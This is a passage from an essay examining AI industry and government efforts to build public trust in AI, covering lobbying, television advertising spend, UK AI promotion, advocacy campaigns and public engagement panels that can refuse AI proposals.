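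Curi reports that supporters expect voters to accept data centres if the industry covers its own costs, pays local taxes and gives communities a choice. Those changes would improve what the industry offers, rather than just its messaging. However, Build American AI was also launching a super PAC to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who don't. A community has less choice if its politicians expect to face a well-funded opponent whenever they vote against a data centre.

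### Television advertising

AI companies are also buying a lot of television advertising in the United States, according to estimates by iSpot, an advertising measurement company, published in Marketing Brew (2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
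| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |

In less than a third of the year, the five companies spent two-thirds of what they had spent in all of 2025. That period includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second slot cost about $8 million, so their spending may have slowed afterward. Television is only part of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* gives an estimate of $426 million for digital advertising in 2025 by a slightly different group of five companies, more than three times the 2024 figure.

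Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that this was an "ad blitz to build trust" and that the companies need trust because they want people's data and money. Digiday's *Facing 'AI slop' and a trust problem, AI platforms invest* describes OpenAI as advertising to ease public anxiety.

Television advertisements mostly pass the publicity test, since viewers know that the company paid for the advertisement and wants them to use its product. But the advertisements leave out evidence of how accurate the product is. In Google's Super Bowl advertisement, a mother and son used Gemini, the company's AI model, to picture their new home. Google could have shown the same happy family if Gemini were half as accurate, so any trust viewers gained from the scene was unwarranted.

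The advertisements may have little effect, though. Marketing Brew reports that reactions to the AI advertisements at the Super Bowl were "sharply negative". Noggle also cites Michael Phillips, who found that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power.

### A government that promotes popular uses first

The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments start with uses of AI that people will notice and like. Britain already does some of this, and a progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* highlights a fund for AI diagnosis that covers a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. These figures show how widely the health service uses the software, but patients would also want to know how many cancers it found or missed compared with doctors working alone.

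techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association, published advice to build trust through tangible benefits instead of "over-zealous marketing". It recommends "relentlessly championing" projects such as an NHS early-warning system for patient safety. Good results from a real system are much better evidence than a slogan. But someone who relentlessly champions one success, and doesn't mention the projects that failed, is marketing too.

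Ministers who promote popular uses don't hide who they are, and X-ray results are relevant to patients who are deciding about X-ray software. Their aim is more of a problem, because the government committed to being the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 before anyone knew how well most of the systems would work. If a minister announced, "We are showing you the X-ray software so that you'll mind less when we use AI to assess benefit claims," many people would still approve of the X-ray software, but they would probably become more suspicious of the benefits system. Promoting a popular project passes the publicity test when ministers do it to justify that project, but may fail when they do it to win support for something else.

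The UK government also has a programme, the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, that helps public bodies test AI on real tasks. It could provide the missing evidence if officials said in advance what would count as failure and then published every result.

### Whether it matters that opponents campaign too

Defenders of the industry can point out that its critics also run campaigns. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, could spend up to $8 million to win support for regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The foundation's research found that the public ranked existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity) as its lowest concern about AI, below job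 losses and effects on human relationships.

That finding could tempt safety campaigners to do what ministers might do with X-rays. If they mainly wanted to prevent human extinction but talked only about jobs because jobs win more support, they would be hiding their purpose. They would not be hiding it if they also cared about jobs or said openly that they had several reasons.

Covert campaigns against data centres exist too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were writing social media posts for a covert campaign against American data centres. This doesn't show that opposition to data centres comes from China. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* cites the technology scholar Samm Sacks, who thinks Chinese state media is probably exploiting arguments Americans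 were already making.

The AI industry is entitled to state its case. Its engineers know things about AI that its critics don't, and if only critics could campaign, the public would hear too little about the benefits. In court, each lawyer argues for one side, and the judge can still reach a fair verdict. But the judge knows which side each lawyer represents, and the lawyers can challenge each other's evidence. The comparison therefore supports the industry's right to campaign under its own name, but not secret payments by either side. A hidden campaign by critics wouldn't entitle the industry to run one too.

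Even two open campaigns may not tell people what they need to know. If one side advertises that AI finds tumours and the other that it destroys jobs, a patient still doesn't know how often the local hospital's software is wrong. Finding out requires a test that someone has to pay for, and both sides may be unwilling to fund it if they can't predict the result.

### Engagement when the public can say no

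Science communication researchers use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge and will accept it once they are taught the facts. A government that relies on this assumption can hold many public meetings without learning anything, because it treats every objection as a misunderstanding to correct.

Sometimes the objectors know something the experts don't. After Chernobyl in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the official advice had ignored what local farmers knew about their land and flocks. Benefits claimants may similarly know that a welfare office's records are full of mistakes, which would matter to anyone planning to use them in an AI system.

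Branch (2026), who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, argues in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* that Americans resist AI because of years of bad conduct by technology companies, not because they don't understand it. Branch dismisses the companies' training schemes for teachers and tradespeople as image repair. This may be unfair to some schemes, since a teacher can learn something useful from a company that wants good publicity. Branch also doesn't show that bad conduct caused the distrust. But in experiments by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it, which also counts against the deficit model's claim that resistance comes from a lack of understanding.

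Ignorance is still a problem in some cases. Most people in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues did not know of any law that applied to AI, and some might worry less if they did. Responsible AI UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS* (2026) describes a "news gap" about how the health service uses AI. It suggests building "well-placed trust" by working with community organisations to tell patients' stories. Stories can help people understand what a system does, but organisers who want well-placed trust should also include the stories of patients whom the software failed.

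Public panels can avoid the deficit model by letting people question the plan as well as learn about it. After Nesta's panel on the note-taking tool for social workers, Kathy Peach told Think Digital Partners that the government's adoption plan was "bound to fail" without public support. Needing that support gives the government a reason to want panels to favour the tool. In a separate survey, 86% of the public and social care users thought the tool could improve services, but someone can think that and still seriously object to it recording a conversation about their children.

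People can really say no only if the organisers agree beforehand to act on a refusal. Before the panel first meets, a welfare office could publicly promise that if the panel rejects a fraud-detection system, the office will either not use it or explain to an elected council why it wants to overrule the panel. The office should let panel members call their own expert witnesses and give them the option of using no AI. It should give claimants enough seats that people who will never face the system can't outvote them.

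A long series of panel decisions can show whether panels are free to refuse, which a single approval can't. Suppose independent reviewers would reject one in five proposed uses of AI. If 20 panels applied the same standard to unrelated proposals, the chance that all 20 would approve is about 1%. Twenty approvals would therefore suggest that the organisers had picked easy cases or that the panels could not really refuse. The organisers should treat a refusal as final unless the proposal changes, because if they keep recruiting new members and asking the same question, they will eventually get a "yes".
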